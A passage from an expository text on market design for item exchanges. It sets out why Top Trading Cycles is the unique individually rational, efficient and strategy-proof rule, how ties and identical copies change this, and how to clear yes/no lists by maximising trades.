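Suppose a rule has the three properties, and consider a ring that would form in round one of TTC. Anna's favourite item is Beth's, Beth's favourite is Carol's, and Carol's favourite is Anna's. We know only the rule's properties, so we have to deduce from them that it carries out this trade.

We first suppose that each of the three lists only her favourite item and her own. Under individual rationality, each then gets one of those two items, so either all three trade or none does, as in the ring of n participants in the first section. All three must trade, because if none did, they could all get their first choice without affecting anyone else, and the outcome would not be Pareto efficient.

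Now suppose Anna submits her true list while Beth and Carol still submit short ones. Anna's short list would get her Beth's item, which is her true favourite, so a strategy-proof rule must also give her that item when she submits her true list. Beth has lost her own item, so she gets Carol's, and Carol then gets Anna's. The same reasoning works if Beth or Carol submits the true list instead.

Next, suppose Anna and Beth both submit their true lists. If either went back to her short list, only one true list would remain, and we have just seen that the ring would then trade. Each of them could therefore get her favourite with her short list, so she also gets it with her true one. Carol's own item goes to Beth, so Carol gets Anna's. If Carol submits her true list too, each of the three could still get her favourite by going back to her short list, so all three get their favourites. For longer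 rings, we continue in the same way until everyone has submitted her true list.

This argument does not depend on what anyone outside the ring submits, so the rule always carries out the round-one rings, and everyone else has to share the remaining items. The same argument then applies to round two, using each person's favourite among the remaining items, and so on until nobody is left. The rule therefore gives the same outcome as TTC in every market.

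In 2016 Sethuraman found a different proof that does not rely on how TTC works. Ekici and Yenmez explain its main idea. Suppose two rules both have the three properties but give Anna different items in some market. We replace her list with a short one containing only the better of those two items, followed by her own. The rule that gave her the better item must still do so, because otherwise she would gain by submitting her old list. The other rule cannot give her that item, because then she would have gained by submitting the short list in place of her old one, so it leaves her with her own item.

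We do the same for anyone else who gets different items under the two rules. In the end, each such person gets her first choice under one rule and keeps her own item under the other. Call the rules A and B, with at least one person doing better under A. All the people who do better under A hold one another's items under that rule, because everyone else's items go to people outside this group. Under B they all keep their own items, although they could trade among themselves and all get their first choices. So B is not Pareto efficient, which contradicts our assumption.

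### Giving up one property at a time

Other rules can satisfy any two of the three properties. If the operator gives up Pareto efficiency, for example, she can ignore the lists and let everyone keep their own item. Nobody loses or has a reason to lie, but there is no point in holding an exchange where nobody trades.

If we give up individual rationality, we can let people pick in a fixed order, regardless of who owns what. Each person gets her favourite of the items left when her turn comes. Her list doesn't affect which items those are, so she cannot gain by lying. The outcome is Pareto efficient by much the same argument as for TTC, with turns in place of rounds. But someone who wants to keep her own item may lose it to a person who picks earlier.

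Giving up strategy-proofness is more tempting. The operator could choose, from all the individually rational and Pareto efficient assignments, the one in which the most people trade. A market of three shows what happens:

| Participant | Wish list, best first | TTC | Most trades | Most trades, if 1 deletes o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | o2, o3, o1 | o2 | o3 | o2 |
| 2 | o1, o2 | o1 | o1 | o1 |
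| 3 | o2, o3 | o3 | o2 | o3 |

Under TTC, 1 and 2 swap and 3 keeps her own item. The most-trades rule has all three trade in a ring, which gives 2 and 3 their first choices and 1 her second. But if 1 deletes o3 from her list, the swap with 2 is the only possible trade, and she gets o2, her first choice.

No individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof rule can avoid this. When participant 1 lists only o2 and her own item, any individually rational and Pareto efficient rule has to carry out the swap. She can therefore get o2 by shortening her list, so a strategy-proof rule must also give it to her when she is honest. That leaves participant 3 with her own item.

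Ma's theorem does not show how often people would lie under the most-trades rule. Participant 1 can safely delete o3 only if she knows something about the other lists. If participant 2 wanted only her own item and participant 3 wanted o1, participant 1 would get o3 with an honest list but no trade with the shortened one. An operator whose participants are strangers might decide that few of them will take that risk. But the operator can no longer tell them that honesty is always best, and some may shorten their lists even when it does not help them, which would lose trades that the rule was supposed to add.

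### Asking for less efficiency

An operator might also settle for a weaker kind of efficiency. Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, gives a practical reason. If an outcome is not Pareto efficient, participants could improve on it by trading again, but they may never discover an improvement that requires a large ring. Two people who would both gain from a swap are much more likely to find each other, so it may be enough to require pair efficiency, which means only that no such pair remains.

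Pair efficiency can be a far weaker requirement than Pareto efficiency. In Ekici's example, the items lie in a circle and each participant ranks them clockwise, starting from a different item. The only Pareto-efficient assignment gives everyone her first choice. But with n participants, where n is at least seven, more than 2^n assignments are pair efficient. One of these gives everyone her second choice. Each person then wants only the item held by her neighbour on one side, and that neighbour wants the next person's item, so no two people would agree to swap.

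Even so, Ekici proved that TTC is the only rule that is individually rational, pair efficient and strategy-proof. To see why, note that our proof of Ma's theorem used Pareto efficiency only to show that a ring trades when its members submit short lists. Goel and Tamura (2026), in *TTC Domains*, show how to reach the same conclusion with pair efficiency. Beth and Carol keep their short lists, and we consider three lists that Anna could submit:

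- **Carol's item, then her own.** Anna and Carol now want each other's items most. Each must get the other's item or keep her own, and if they kept their own they would both gain by swapping. So they swap.
- **Beth's item, then Carol's, then her own.** Anna could get Carol's item with the previous list, so strategy-proofness guarantees her Carol's item or Beth's. If she got Carol's, Beth would have to keep her own, and Anna and Beth would both gain by swapping. So Anna gets Beth's item.
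- **Beth's item, then her own.** This is Anna's short list. She could get Beth's item with the previous list, so she gets it with this one too, and the whole ring trades.

In a longer ring, Anna starts with the item of the last member and works back towards Beth's in the same way.

Ekici and Yenmez replace efficiency with a condition on the items that people brought. They call an assignment pair rational if no two participants could swap their original items so that one is better off than under the assignment and the other is no worse off. Pair efficiency instead concerns swaps of the items they were assigned. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 brought items o1, o2 and o3. Participant 1 ranks the items o2, o3, o1, participant 2 ranks them o3, o1, o2, and participant 3 ranks them o1, o2, o3. If everyone gets her second choice, no two of them want to swap their assigned items. But if 1 and 3 had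 swapped their original items, 1 would still have received o3, and 3 would have received her first choice.

An assignment is individually rational and pair rational if it passes the core test for every group of one or two people. Ekici and Yenmez prove that TTC is the only strategy-proof rule whose assignments always meet both conditions. So an operator who wants honest lists and no objections from any individual or pair has to choose the core assignment, which no group of any size objects to.

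They then show that even less is enough. TTC is the only strategy-proof rule that meets these demands:

- Anyone who ranks her own item first keeps it.
- Two people who rank each other's items first swap.
- If Anna ranks Beth's item second and Beth ranks Anna's first, then either Anna gets her first choice or the two swap.

For a strategy-proof rule, the demand about one's own item implies individual rationality, because anyone who ended up with something worse than her own item could have kept it by ranking it first. The two demands about pairs are weak by themselves. In one market with ten participants, they allow 40,320 assignments, while pair rationality allows only one. They become powerful when combined with strategy-proofness, but then no rule can meet all these demands and also cap the length of its cycles, as a later section explains.

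Weakening the efficiency requirement gives the operator few other rules to choose from. Klaus's *Characterizing general top trading cycles mechanisms* lists a 2001 theorem by Takamiya, which shows that TTC is the only group strategy-proof and individually rational rule that gives everyone her first choice whenever that is possible for all of them at once. Miyagawa showed in 2002 that we can drop efficiency altogether and still be left with only two individually rational and strategy-proof rules, provided the rule must also be non-bossy and not depend on participants' names. Those two are TTC and the rule under which nobody trades.

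### When some rankings cannot occur

The proof of Ma's theorem relies on participants being able to submit short lists. In the market of three, participant 1 also used a short list to get o2 back. If nobody could truly have that ranking, the operator could reject it and so rule out this lie.

Suppose the three items are flats, with o1 small, o3 medium and o2 large. Each participant has an ideal size and likes a flat less the further it is from that size in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked. Participant 1 likes the large flat best, so the medium one must come second and her own small one last. Participant 2 likes the small flat best, so she now lists the medium one between it and her own large one. This addition to her list does not change the outcome under TTC or the most-trades rule.

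The operator can now carry out the ring of three in this market and use TTC for every other combination of lists. Participant 1 gets the medium flat. If she pretends medium is her ideal, she still gets it, and if she pretends small is her ideal, she keeps her own flat. No list the operator accepts gets her the large flat. Participants 2 and 3 get their first choice, so they can't gain by lying. This is a small case of a rule that Goel and Tamura construct and prove to be individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof.

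They also determine exactly when such alternatives exist. Their top-two condition requires that, within every subset of the items, if two items can each be ranked first, it must be possible to rank either one first and the other second. If the possible rankings satisfy this condition, TTC is the only individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof rule. Otherwise there is at least one more. Single-peaked rankings fail the condition because a small flat and a large flat can each come first, but nobody who ranks one of them first can rank the other second when a medium flat is available.

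The condition fails even if the only rankings ruled out are those that put one particular item first and another particular item second. With ten items, that removes one ranking in 90, which is enough for another rule to exist.

Goel and Tamura show that TTC is still the only rule under another restriction, where participants all agree on some comparisons and are free to disagree on the rest. In kidney exchange, for example, every patient may prefer a younger donor's kidney to an older one's, other things being equal.

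The same is true of single-dipped rankings, in which each participant has a least favourite point on a line and likes items more the further they are from it. Houses along a road might be ranked this way if each participant wants to live far from some place she dislikes. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Pair rationality and top trading cycles on single-peaked and single-dipped domains*, show that we don't even need strategy-proofness for these rankings. Everyone's favourite is one of the two houses at the ends of the road. Either the owner of an end house wants to keep it, or the owners of the two end houses want to swap. Individual rationality and pair rationality settle both cases, and we can repeat the argument with the remaining houses.

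I would be cautious about restricting the allowed rankings to get more trades. The restriction has to fit the participants' real preferences, because anyone whose real ranking is excluded has to submit a false one. The operator also has to enforce it. A form that lets participants leave out any item would let participant 1 leave out the medium flat, so the operator would have to ask for a complete ranking or an ideal size. The gain may also be small. With three flats there are four single-peaked rankings, so three participants can submit 64 combinations of lists, and the rule above differs from TTC in only one.

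In that one case the outcome is also outside the core. Participants 1 and 2 could have swapped privately, which would have given 1 the large flat and left 2 no worse off. Ekici and Yenmez found a rule for single-peaked rankings that is strategy-proof, individually rational and pair rational but differs from TTC. With three participants, however, it replaces some of TTC's rings of three with a swap between two of the members, so it makes fewer trades.

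### Letting chance decide

Participants 1 and 3 both want o2 most, and neither of them owns it. Tossing a coin to choose between the swap and the ring of three still gives participant 1 a reason to lie. If she is honest, she gets o2 half the time, but if she deletes o3 from her wish list, she gets o2 for certain.

*A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (Donthu, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Ma's theorem to rules that use lotteries. Here, one lottery counts as at least as good as another if it gives a person at least as high a chance of getting their first choice, one of their top two, and so on down the list. With this definition, TTC is still the only individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof rule, even though it uses no lotteries.

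The proof is similar to the one for Ma's theorem. When the members of a ring submit short lists, each gets her favourite with some probability and otherwise keeps her own item. If that probability were below 1, the operator could raise it for all of them without affecting anyone else, so efficiency requires it to be 1. Strategy-proofness then keeps it at 1 as the members go back to their true lists.

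Donthu and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, in which the only honesty requirement is that nobody can raise her chance of getting her first choice by lying. This theorem seems wrong to me for four or more participants. Suppose a fourth person joins the market of three and wants only to keep her own item, o4. Suppose also that participant 1 now ranks o4 above everything else. Consider a rule that carries out the ring of three whenever 1, 2 and 4 submit these lists and 3 puts o2 first, and otherwise follows TTC. It is individually rational and Pareto efficient. Participant 1 can still get o2 instead of o3 by deleting o3, but the weaker requirement allows this because o2 is no longer her first choice. The rule therefore meets all the conditions of the stronger theorem but is not TTC.

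The theorem with full strategy-proofness also assumes that each participant starts with one particular item. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman (2011) studied participants who start with shares of several items. When four participants each start with a one-in-four chance of each of four items, no rule has all three properties.

### Rules that do not protect ownership

If the operator does not have to let people keep their own items, she has many more rules to choose from. Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, describe every rule that is both Pareto efficient and group strategy-proof. They call these rules "trading cycles", but I will call them owner-and-broker rules to avoid confusion with the rings.

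An owner-and-broker rule works in rounds, like TTC. In each round, either an owner or a broker controls each remaining item. An owner can keep the item or trade it. A broker can trade it but cannot take it for herself while anyone else is still in the market, so she points at her favourite among the other items. One person can control several items, and when she leaves, any items she did not trade pass to other people in a way the operator fixed in advance.

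Under TTC, each person owns the item she brought. When people pick in a fixed order, the person whose turn it is owns everything that is left. Svensson showed in 1999 that picking in a fixed order is the only group strategy-proof method that does not depend on the items' names.

Pycia and Ünver give an example with a broker. Three participants all rank the items in the order o1, o2, o3. Participant 1 is the broker of o1, and the other two own their items. Participants 2 and 3 both point at o1. As its broker, participant 1 is not allowed to point at o1, so she points at o2. She and participant 2 swap, and participant 3 keeps o3. Under TTC, nobody would have traded, because participant 1 would have kept her own item.

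The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because participant 1 could get o1 only by taking it from participant 2, who also likes it best. Honesty is still safe, because the rules for passing on control ensure that the set of items a person can get never shrinks while she waits. But the rule is not individually rational, because participant 1 had to give up her favourite item.

A broker can be useful when the participants do not really own the items. Pycia and Ünver imagine a manager who assigns one task to each employee and knows that one employee is bad at one of the tasks. He wants to avoid giving her that task, provided the result is still efficient for the employees. If he makes her the broker of that task, she can trade it for another, and nobody has a reason to lie about which tasks they prefer.

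In an exchange where everyone brings her own item, individual rationality rules out brokers. A participant who ranks her own item first must be able to keep it, so she must be its owner, and she remains its owner until she leaves. Because everyone owns the item she brought, no item is left to broker, and TTC is the only remaining owner-and-broker rule.

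## Handling ties in ranked lists

TTC needs one arrow from each participant, so someone has to break the ties before it can start. The simplest method, as mentioned in the first section, is to use an order of the items fixed in advance, for example by registration date. Honesty is still safe, because each participant gets the best item within her reach according to the completed list, and that list never contradicts her own. But the method can waste trades, as this market shows:

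| Participant | Wish list, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | o2 and o3 (tied), o1 |
| 2 | o1, o2 |
| 3 | o2, o3 |

If the operator breaks the tie in favour of o2, participants 1 and 2 swap in round one and 3 keeps her own item. But 1 would be just as happy with o3. If all three traded in a ring instead, with 1 getting o3, 3 getting o2 and 2 getting o1, everyone would get a favourite, so the swap is not Pareto efficient.

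Breaking the tie in favour of o3 would have produced the ring, but the operator has to choose the tie-breaking order before she sees the lists. If participant 2 had wanted only o3 and participant 3 only o1, favouring o3 would have led 1 and 3 to swap and left 2 out, while breaking the tie the other way would have produced a ring of all three.

The operator might consider trying every way of breaking the ties and keeping the best result. Alcalde-Unzu and Molis (2010) show in *Exchange of indivisible goods and indifferences* that even this can fail. In their market of five, only one participant has a tie:

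| Participant | Wish list, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | o2, o1 |
| 2 | o3, o2 |
| 3 | o4 and o5 (tied), o3 |
| 4 | o1, o5, o4 |
| 5 | o2, o4, o5 |

If 3 points at o4, participants 1 to 4 trade in a ring and 5 keeps o5. Participant 3 then holds o4, which 5 prefers to o5. Since 3 likes the two items equally, swapping them would help 5 and hurt nobody. If 3 points at o5 instead, 2, 3 and 5 trade while 1 and 4 keep their own items. Participant 3 then holds o5, which 4 prefers to o4, so a swap between 3 and 4 would help 4 and hurt nobody.

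The operator also can no longer explain the outcome with prices. Suppose she makes the extra swap after the first of these outcomes, so that 1 has o2, 4 has o1 and 5 has o4. Participant 1 paid for o2 by selling o1, so o2 costs no more than o1. Participant 4 paid for o1 by selling o4, so o1 costs no more than o4. So 5, who could afford o4, could also have afforded o2, which she likes better. No prices fit this outcome or the other efficient one.

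### What ties do to the core

In the market of three, the ring is the only core assignment. The swap between 1 and 2 is outside the core because a trade among all three could help 3 and hurt nobody. Fixed tie-breaking can therefore produce an assignment outside the core even when a core assignment exists.

When lists contain ties, sometimes every allocation leaves a group whose members could trade among themselves so that one gains and none loses. Suppose participant 1 owns o1 and likes o2 and o3 equally, while their owners, participants 2 and 3, both want o1 most. Only one of them can have it, and the other can always offer participant 1 an equally good item. If 1 swaps with 2, then 1 and 3 could have traded instead, which would make 3 better off and 1 no worse off. If 1 swaps with 3, the same is true of 1 and 2.

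The core can also contain several assignments. If three participants each like the other two items equally and better than their own, a three-way trade in either direction is in the core. This causes no difficulty, because everyone is indifferent between any two core assignments.

Under Shapley and Scarf's looser test, a group objects only if every member would gain. Some assignment always passes this test, and TTC's assignment passes no matter how the operator breaks ties. But passing the test doesn't guarantee efficiency, since both wasteful outcomes in the market of five also pass.

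### A rule that keeps people in the market

In the market of three, the mistake was to let participant 1 leave as soon as she had a favourite item. She had nothing more to gain, but she could still have passed o2 on to 3. The top cycles rules, which Jaramillo and Manjunath (2012) introduced in *The difference indifference makes in strategy-proof allocation of objects*, keep such people in the market. Call a participant satisfied if she holds one of her favourites among the remaining items. The operator fixes a priority order of the participants in advance and then works in rounds:

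1. Draw an arrow from each participant to every holder of one of her favourite remaining items, including herself if she holds one.
2. Look for a group of satisfied participants whose arrows all stay within the group. Remove them with the items they hold, redraw the arrows, and repeat until there is no such group.
3. Choose one arrow for each person who remains.
4. Pass the items along every ring of chosen arrows. Everyone stays in the market with her new item, and the next round begins.

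In step 3, a participant keeps her arrow from the previous round if the person she pointed at has not traded. Otherwise, if she has a single favourite, she points at its holder. If she has several, she points at the highest-priority unsatisfied holder. If all the holders are satisfied, she points at the one with the shortest route of arrows to an unsatisfied participant, using priority to choose between equal routes. If there is no such route, she points at the highest-priority person, other than herself, who holds one of her favourites.

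Suppose the priority order in the market of three is 1, 2, 3. Nobody is satisfied at first. Participant 1 can point at 2 or 3 and picks 2, so 1 and 2 swap, just as under fixed tie-breaking. In round two, participant 2 holds the only item she wants and leaves. Participant 1 is satisfied with o2, but she has to stay because one of her arrows leads to 3, who is unsatisfied. She points at 3, who points at her, and they swap. Everyone now has a favourite, so 1 and 3 can leave. The swaps happen only in the operator's records, and the participants see only the final result, the ring of three.

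The proof of Pareto efficiency is similar to the one for TTC. Each member of the first group to leave holds one of her favourite items, and all her favourites are inside the group. If an outsider took one of these items, some member would have to take an outside item, which she likes less. We can therefore set the group aside and apply the same argument to the next one.

The result also passes the looser core test. If every member of a group could gain by trading the items they brought, each would want an item that had left the market before she first traded, so that item's original owner must have traded or left before her. Following this around the ring of would-be traders implies that someone traded before she herself did, which is impossible.

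The priority order can greatly affect who gets what. In the market of five, if participant 4 comes before 5, then 1 and 4 get their first choices and 5 gets her second. If 5 comes before 4, then 5 gets her first choice, 4 gets her second and 1 keeps her own item. Participant 1's result depends on 4's place in the order, not her own. Alcalde-Unzu and Molis use a priority order of the items in their own rule, and suggest drawing it by lot if there is no natural basis for one, such as seniority. Drawing lots does not make their rule any less safe for honest participants.

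### Which choices of arrow keep honesty safe

Steps 1, 2 and 4 guarantee efficiency whatever arrows the operator chooses in step 3, provided the process ends. Strategy-proofness depends on the choice. Saban and Sethuraman (2013), in *House Allocation with Indifferences*, give an example in which everybody simply points at the highest-priority other person who holds one of her favourites. The priority order is 1 to 5:

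| Participant | Items she wants, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | o3 and o5 (tied) |
| 2 | o1, o4 |
| 3 | o1 |
| 4 | o2 and o3 (tied) |
| 5 | o4 |

In round one, 4 points at 2, so 2 could get o4 by pointing back. But she honestly points at 1, who swaps with 3. Participant 1 now holds o3, which 4 likes as much as o2, and 1 has higher priority than 2, so 4 points at 1 instead of 2. Participants 1, 5 and 4 then trade in a ring, 5 leaves with o4, and 2 gets neither of the items she wanted. If she had falsely ranked o4 first, she would have got it in round one.

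Under TTC this cannot happen, because the people who point at a participant keep pointing at her while she waits. With ties, they may find an equally good item elsewhere. Saban and Sethuraman therefore impose two conditions on the choice of arrows:

- **Persistence.** If a path of chosen arrows leads to an unsatisfied participant, it stays in place until she trades or leaves.
- **Independence.** If an unsatisfied participant changes where she points, nobody else's chosen arrow changes in that round.

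Saban and Sethuraman construct a rule that satisfies persistence and independence but that one participant in a market of seven can manipulate. A rule that satisfies both conditions is strategy-proof if and only if it also satisfies a third, local invariance. Suppose Anna gets an item that she prefers to her own and that she listed as tied with others. Local invariance requires that she still get it if she moves it just above those others and changes nothing else. The designer of such a rule therefore needs to check only this kind of change to a list, not every possible lie. Saban and Sethuraman leave open whether a strategy-proof rule must satisfy persistence and independence.

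### How long the calculation takes

When lists contain ties, several rules are individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, so Ma's theorem no longer limits the operator to one. Their running times differ greatly. In the table, n is the number of participants, m the total number of list entries and γ the size of the largest tie. The last column assumes 1,000 participants with 20 acceptable items each, possibly all tied, and ignores constant factors.

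| Rule | Worst-case growth | Approximate steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTC with fixed tie-breaking (not efficient) | m | 21,000 |
| Highest priority object | n² log n + n²γ | 30 million |
| Plaxton's rule | n³ | 1 billion |
| Top cycles | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Top trading absorbing sets | exponential | no practical limit |

A computer that carries out a billion steps a second would need at most about a second for Plaxton's rule and at most about 30 years for top cycles. A real exchange may take far less time.

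Under Alcalde-Unzu and Molis's rule, top trading absorbing sets, a participant with several favourites points at the highest-priority one she has not yet held. The rule always picks a core assignment if one exists, but satisfied participants may pass items among themselves for many rounds before anybody gains. Saban and Sethuraman's highest priority object rule avoids this. Each unsatisfied participant first points at her highest-priority favourite. The program then adds the satisfied participants one at a time, each pointing at someone whose arrow is already set. Every path of arrows therefore leads to an unsatisfied participant, so every ring contains somebody who gains, and the number of rounds grows no faster than n.

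### What the operator gives up

None of these rules is group strategy-proof. *Coalitional strategy-proof house allocation* (Ehlers, 2002) proves that no Pareto-efficient rule can be if ties are allowed at any position in the list. The theorem is about allocating items that nobody owns at the start, but it also covers exchanges. If all strict rankings are possible, Pareto efficiency and group strategy-proofness are compatible only when ties are confined to the bottom of the list, where a participant is indifferent among everything below a certain point.

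The market with no core assignment is enough to show the conflict for an individually rational rule. Participant 1 likes o2 and o3 equally, and 2 and 3 both want o1. An efficient rule must have 1 swap with one of them, say 2. If 1 then deletes o2 from her list, the rule must have her swap with 3. She is as happy as before and 3 is better off, so 1 and 3 have manipulated the rule as a group. If the rule had chosen 3, participant 1 could have done the same for 2.

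A participant with a tie in her list can help a friend without getting a worse item herself, or sell that help to a stranger. No participant acting alone can get a better item by lying, which probably matters more when most participants don't know one another.

Non-bossiness creates a similar conflict. In *Top Trading with Fixed Tie-Breaking in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, Ehlers (2012) reports a result by Bogomolnaia, Deb and himself which implies that no rule for tied lists is individually rational, Pareto efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy. He takes this as a reason to keep fixed tie-breaking, which has all of these properties except Pareto efficiency and meets only the much weaker requirement that no other assignment would make every participant better off. Ehlers proves that if we add a consistency condition, fixed tie-breaking is essentially the only rule left. Consistency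 means that when a group trades only among its own members, removing the group does not change what anyone else gets.

This seems a bad trade-off for most exchanges. In the first market of three, the wasteful swap meets the weaker requirement because it already gives 1 and 2 a favourite item each. Fixed tie-breaking also doesn't prevent favours, since 1 could have deleted o2 from her list to help 3. Non-bossiness doesn't rule out this lie, because it covers only lies that leave the liar with the same item, and 1 would have moved from o2 to an equally good o3.

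### Identical copies

Fixed tie-breaking works much better when the tied items are copies of the same thing. Sandholtz and Tai prove that if everyone is indifferent between copies of the same type of item and ranks the types strictly, TTC is again Pareto efficient and group strategy-proof, however the operator breaks the ties. They also prove that TTC finds a core assignment if one exists.

The earlier failures arose because one participant was indifferent between two items while another was not. When participant 1 got o2 instead of o3, this mattered to participant 3, who preferred o2. If o2 and o3 were copies, participant 3 would have no reason to want the exchange. The favour in the market with no core assignment would also be impossible, because participant 1 could ask only for the type and so could not steer the trade towards participant 3.

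Sandholtz and Tai also show that the result fails if the form accepts any ranking beyond those of the types. Under at least one tie-breaking rule, the procedure is then no longer guaranteed to be efficient or to find the core. Group strategy-proofness also fails, provided that any participant who may rank one item above another may also rank them in the opposite order.

The operator therefore has to define the types carefully. Two student rooms with the same floor plan may be on different floors, and some students may care about the view. If she treats the rooms as one type, she may miss trades they want. If she treats them as two types when nobody cares, she lets participants favour their friends. Sandholtz and Tai describe a similar problem at a primary school in San Francisco, where about a quarter of some 120 places are in a Cantonese programme. Families rank these places separately from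 the ordinary ones, but a family whose child already speaks Cantonese may be indifferent between the two while others are not.

One might expect TTC to be the only good rule for identical copies, as it is for strict lists. In November 2026 Klaus showed that it is not. In her example, participants 1, 2 and 3 own copies of type A, and 4 and 5 own copies of type B. Her rule follows TTC with a particular way of breaking ties, except when all five want the type they do not have:

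| Participant | Brings | Receives under TTC | Receives under Klaus's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | A (her own) |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A (her own) | B |
| 4 | B | A | A |
| 5 | B | A | A |

Klaus's rule is individually rational, Pareto efficient, group strategy-proof, non-bossy and consistent. Participant 1 is the only one who does not get the type she prefers. The only other list she can submit is one that ranks type A higher, and if she submits it, she keeps her own item and the outcome is the same.

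No way of breaking ties makes TTC produce Klaus's rule. When everyone but 5 wants the other type, 1 trades with 4 under Klaus's rule, which happens under TTC only if 4 breaks her tie in favour of 1's item. When everyone but 4 wants the other type, 1 trades with 5, so 5 must also favour 1's item. But then, when all five want the other type, 4 and 5 both point at 1, so 1 is certain to trade under TTC, whereas Klaus's rule leaves her out.

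The proof of Ma's theorem relies on a participant being able to submit a short list. It fails here because a participant who can rank only types cannot submit that list if her favourite item or her own has a copy. Klaus also checked smaller cases by computer and found that, with two types, such a rule exists only if the fixed group has at least five members.

An operator with two types has little reason to look for alternatives to TTC, because every individually rational and Pareto-efficient rule gives the same number of people the type they want. If three owners of A want B and two owners of B want A, two from each side will trade, and the rules can differ only in which owner of A is left out.

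### When to let participants state ties

If the items come in identical copies, the operator should ask participants to rank the types and use TTC with a fixed tie-break. This method is fast, and Sandholtz and Tai point out that it is easier to explain than the rules for general ties.

Forbidding ties does not solve the problem when they are a matter of taste. A board-game owner who likes two games equally will put one first at random, which has the same effect as a fixed tie-break. The outcome then looks efficient according to the submitted lists, although the participants could still have made further trades. It is better to let her state the tie and to use a rule such as highest priority object, with a priority order that the operator draws and publishes before the lists come in. If ties are rare, the extra trades may not justify a rule that is harder to explain. An operator who has tied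 lists from an earlier exchange can check this by running both that rule and a fixed tie-break on them.

The form should say that a tie means "equally good", not "also acceptable". Someone who slightly prefers one item to another should rank it higher, because under a strategy-proof rule declaring a tie cannot help her and may leave her with the item she likes less.

The operator also has to decide whether a participant may rank another item level with her own. Such a tie can help others. If participant 1 is indifferent between her own item o1 and participant 2's item o2, and 2 prefers o1, an efficient rule makes them swap although 1 gains nothing. Ehlers assumes in his main theorem that people are never indifferent in this way, because they would rather avoid the trouble of moving. The same assumption seems sensible for games that someone has to pack and post, so the form can leave this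 option out. If most participants would put everything they accept into a single tie, a yes/no list collects the same information with less effort.

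## Clearing yes/no lists by making as many trades as possible

A yes/no list is a tied list in which everything acceptable belongs to one tie, so the operator could clear it with a rule from the previous section. But those rules guarantee only Pareto efficiency, and some efficient outcomes have fewer trades than others. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005), in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, give an example much like this one:

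| Participant | Acceptable items |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | o2, o3 |
| 2 | o1 |
| 3 | o4 |
| 4 | o1 |

Participant 1 can swap with 2 or trade in a ring with 3 and 4. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, because the operator can help anyone left out only by taking participant 1's item, o1, away from whoever received it. But the swap gives two people something they want, while the ring gives three. Yes/no lists don't show who wants an item more, so the natural aim is to have as many people trade as possible.

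### Finding the largest outcome

If rings can be any length, the operator can use a method that Abraham and colleagues describe. She draws a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each item. In each row, the items on the participant's list get a weight of 1, the participant's own item gets 0, and the other cells stay blank.

| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
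| Participant 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Participant 3 | | | 0 | 1 |
| Participant 4 | 1 | | | 0 |

She then picks one filled cell in every row and every column so that the total is as large as possible. This is called a maximum-weight perfect matching, where "perfect" means that every participant is paired with exactly one item. Any such choice describes a set of rings, because a participant whose item goes to someone else can't be paired with it herself and must receive an item from her list. This market has only three choices: everyone keeps her own item, for a total of 0; 1 and 2 swap, for a total of 2; or 1, 3 and 4 trade in a ring, for a total of 3.

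A large exchange has too many choices to try one by one, so a program can start from any choice and look for a round of changes that raises the total. Suppose it starts from the swap. Participant 1 takes o3 instead of o2, participant 3 takes o4, participant 4 takes o1, and participant 2, who has lost o1, takes back o2. Participants 3 and 4 gain a point each and participant 2 loses one, so the total rises from 2 to 3.

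As long as a better choice exists, some round of changes raises the total. When the better choice replaces the current one, everyone whose item changes takes it from someone else whose item changes, so the changes split into separate rounds, just as a reassignment splits into rings. Together these rounds raise the total, so at least one of them must raise it on its own. Each such round adds at least 1, so n participants need at most n rounds. Aziz (2016) notes in *Mechanisms for House Allocation with Existing Tenants under Dichotomous Preferences* that standard methods take time that grows with the cube of n. For 1,000 participants, that is about a second, as with Plaxton's rule.

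The operator must leave the cells for unwanted items blank instead of filling them with zeros. In one of Aziz's examples, participants 1 and 2 want each other's items, 3 also wants o1, and 4 also wants o2. With zeros in the blank cells, the operator could give o1 to 3 and o2 to 4, and give 3's and 4's items to 1 and 2. The total would be 2, the same as for a swap between 1 and 2, but 1 and 2 would have given up their items for ones they don't want.

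With the blanks in place, the largest outcome also passes Shapley and Scarf's looser test for the core, under which a group objects only if every member would gain. Only people who kept their own items can gain. If some of them could trade among themselves, the operator could have added that trade without changing anyone else's, so the outcome would not have been the largest. As in the previous section, some markets may have no outcome that passes the stricter test, and the market of four has none.

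### Why an honest list is safe

Several outcomes may tie for the most trades, and whether honesty is safe depends on how the operator chooses among them. Hatfield (2005), in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, a comment on the paper by Roth and colleagues, identified the key requirement, which he called consistency: if a rule chooses an outcome from a set of possible outcomes, it must also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. The operator can meet this requirement by ranking all conceivable outcomes before seeing the lists, putting those with more trades first, and then choosing the highest-ranked outcome that the lists allow.

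If Anna trades when she is honest, she has nothing more to gain, because all the items on her list are worth the same to her. Suppose instead that she keeps her own item. She could lie in two ways:

- **Deleting wishes.** This rules out only outcomes in which Anna trades. She does not trade in the outcome that the rule chose, so that outcome is still possible, and by consistency the rule chooses it again.
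- **Adding items she does not want.** Every outcome that this makes possible gives her one of those items. If the rule chooses one of these, she is worse off than before. If it chooses an outcome that was already possible, consistency implies that it is the same one as before, and she still keeps her own item.

A lie that does both is a deletion followed by an addition, so it doesn't help her either. The proof doesn't depend on the length of the rings. Hatfield points out that the result also covers three-way exchanges and regional restrictions, although the next section shows that limiting the rings' length can make the calculation much harder.

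The same reasoning shows that Anna cannot lose her trade when more people want her item. If Beth adds Anna's item to her list, Beth receives it in every outcome that becomes possible, so Anna trades in all of them.

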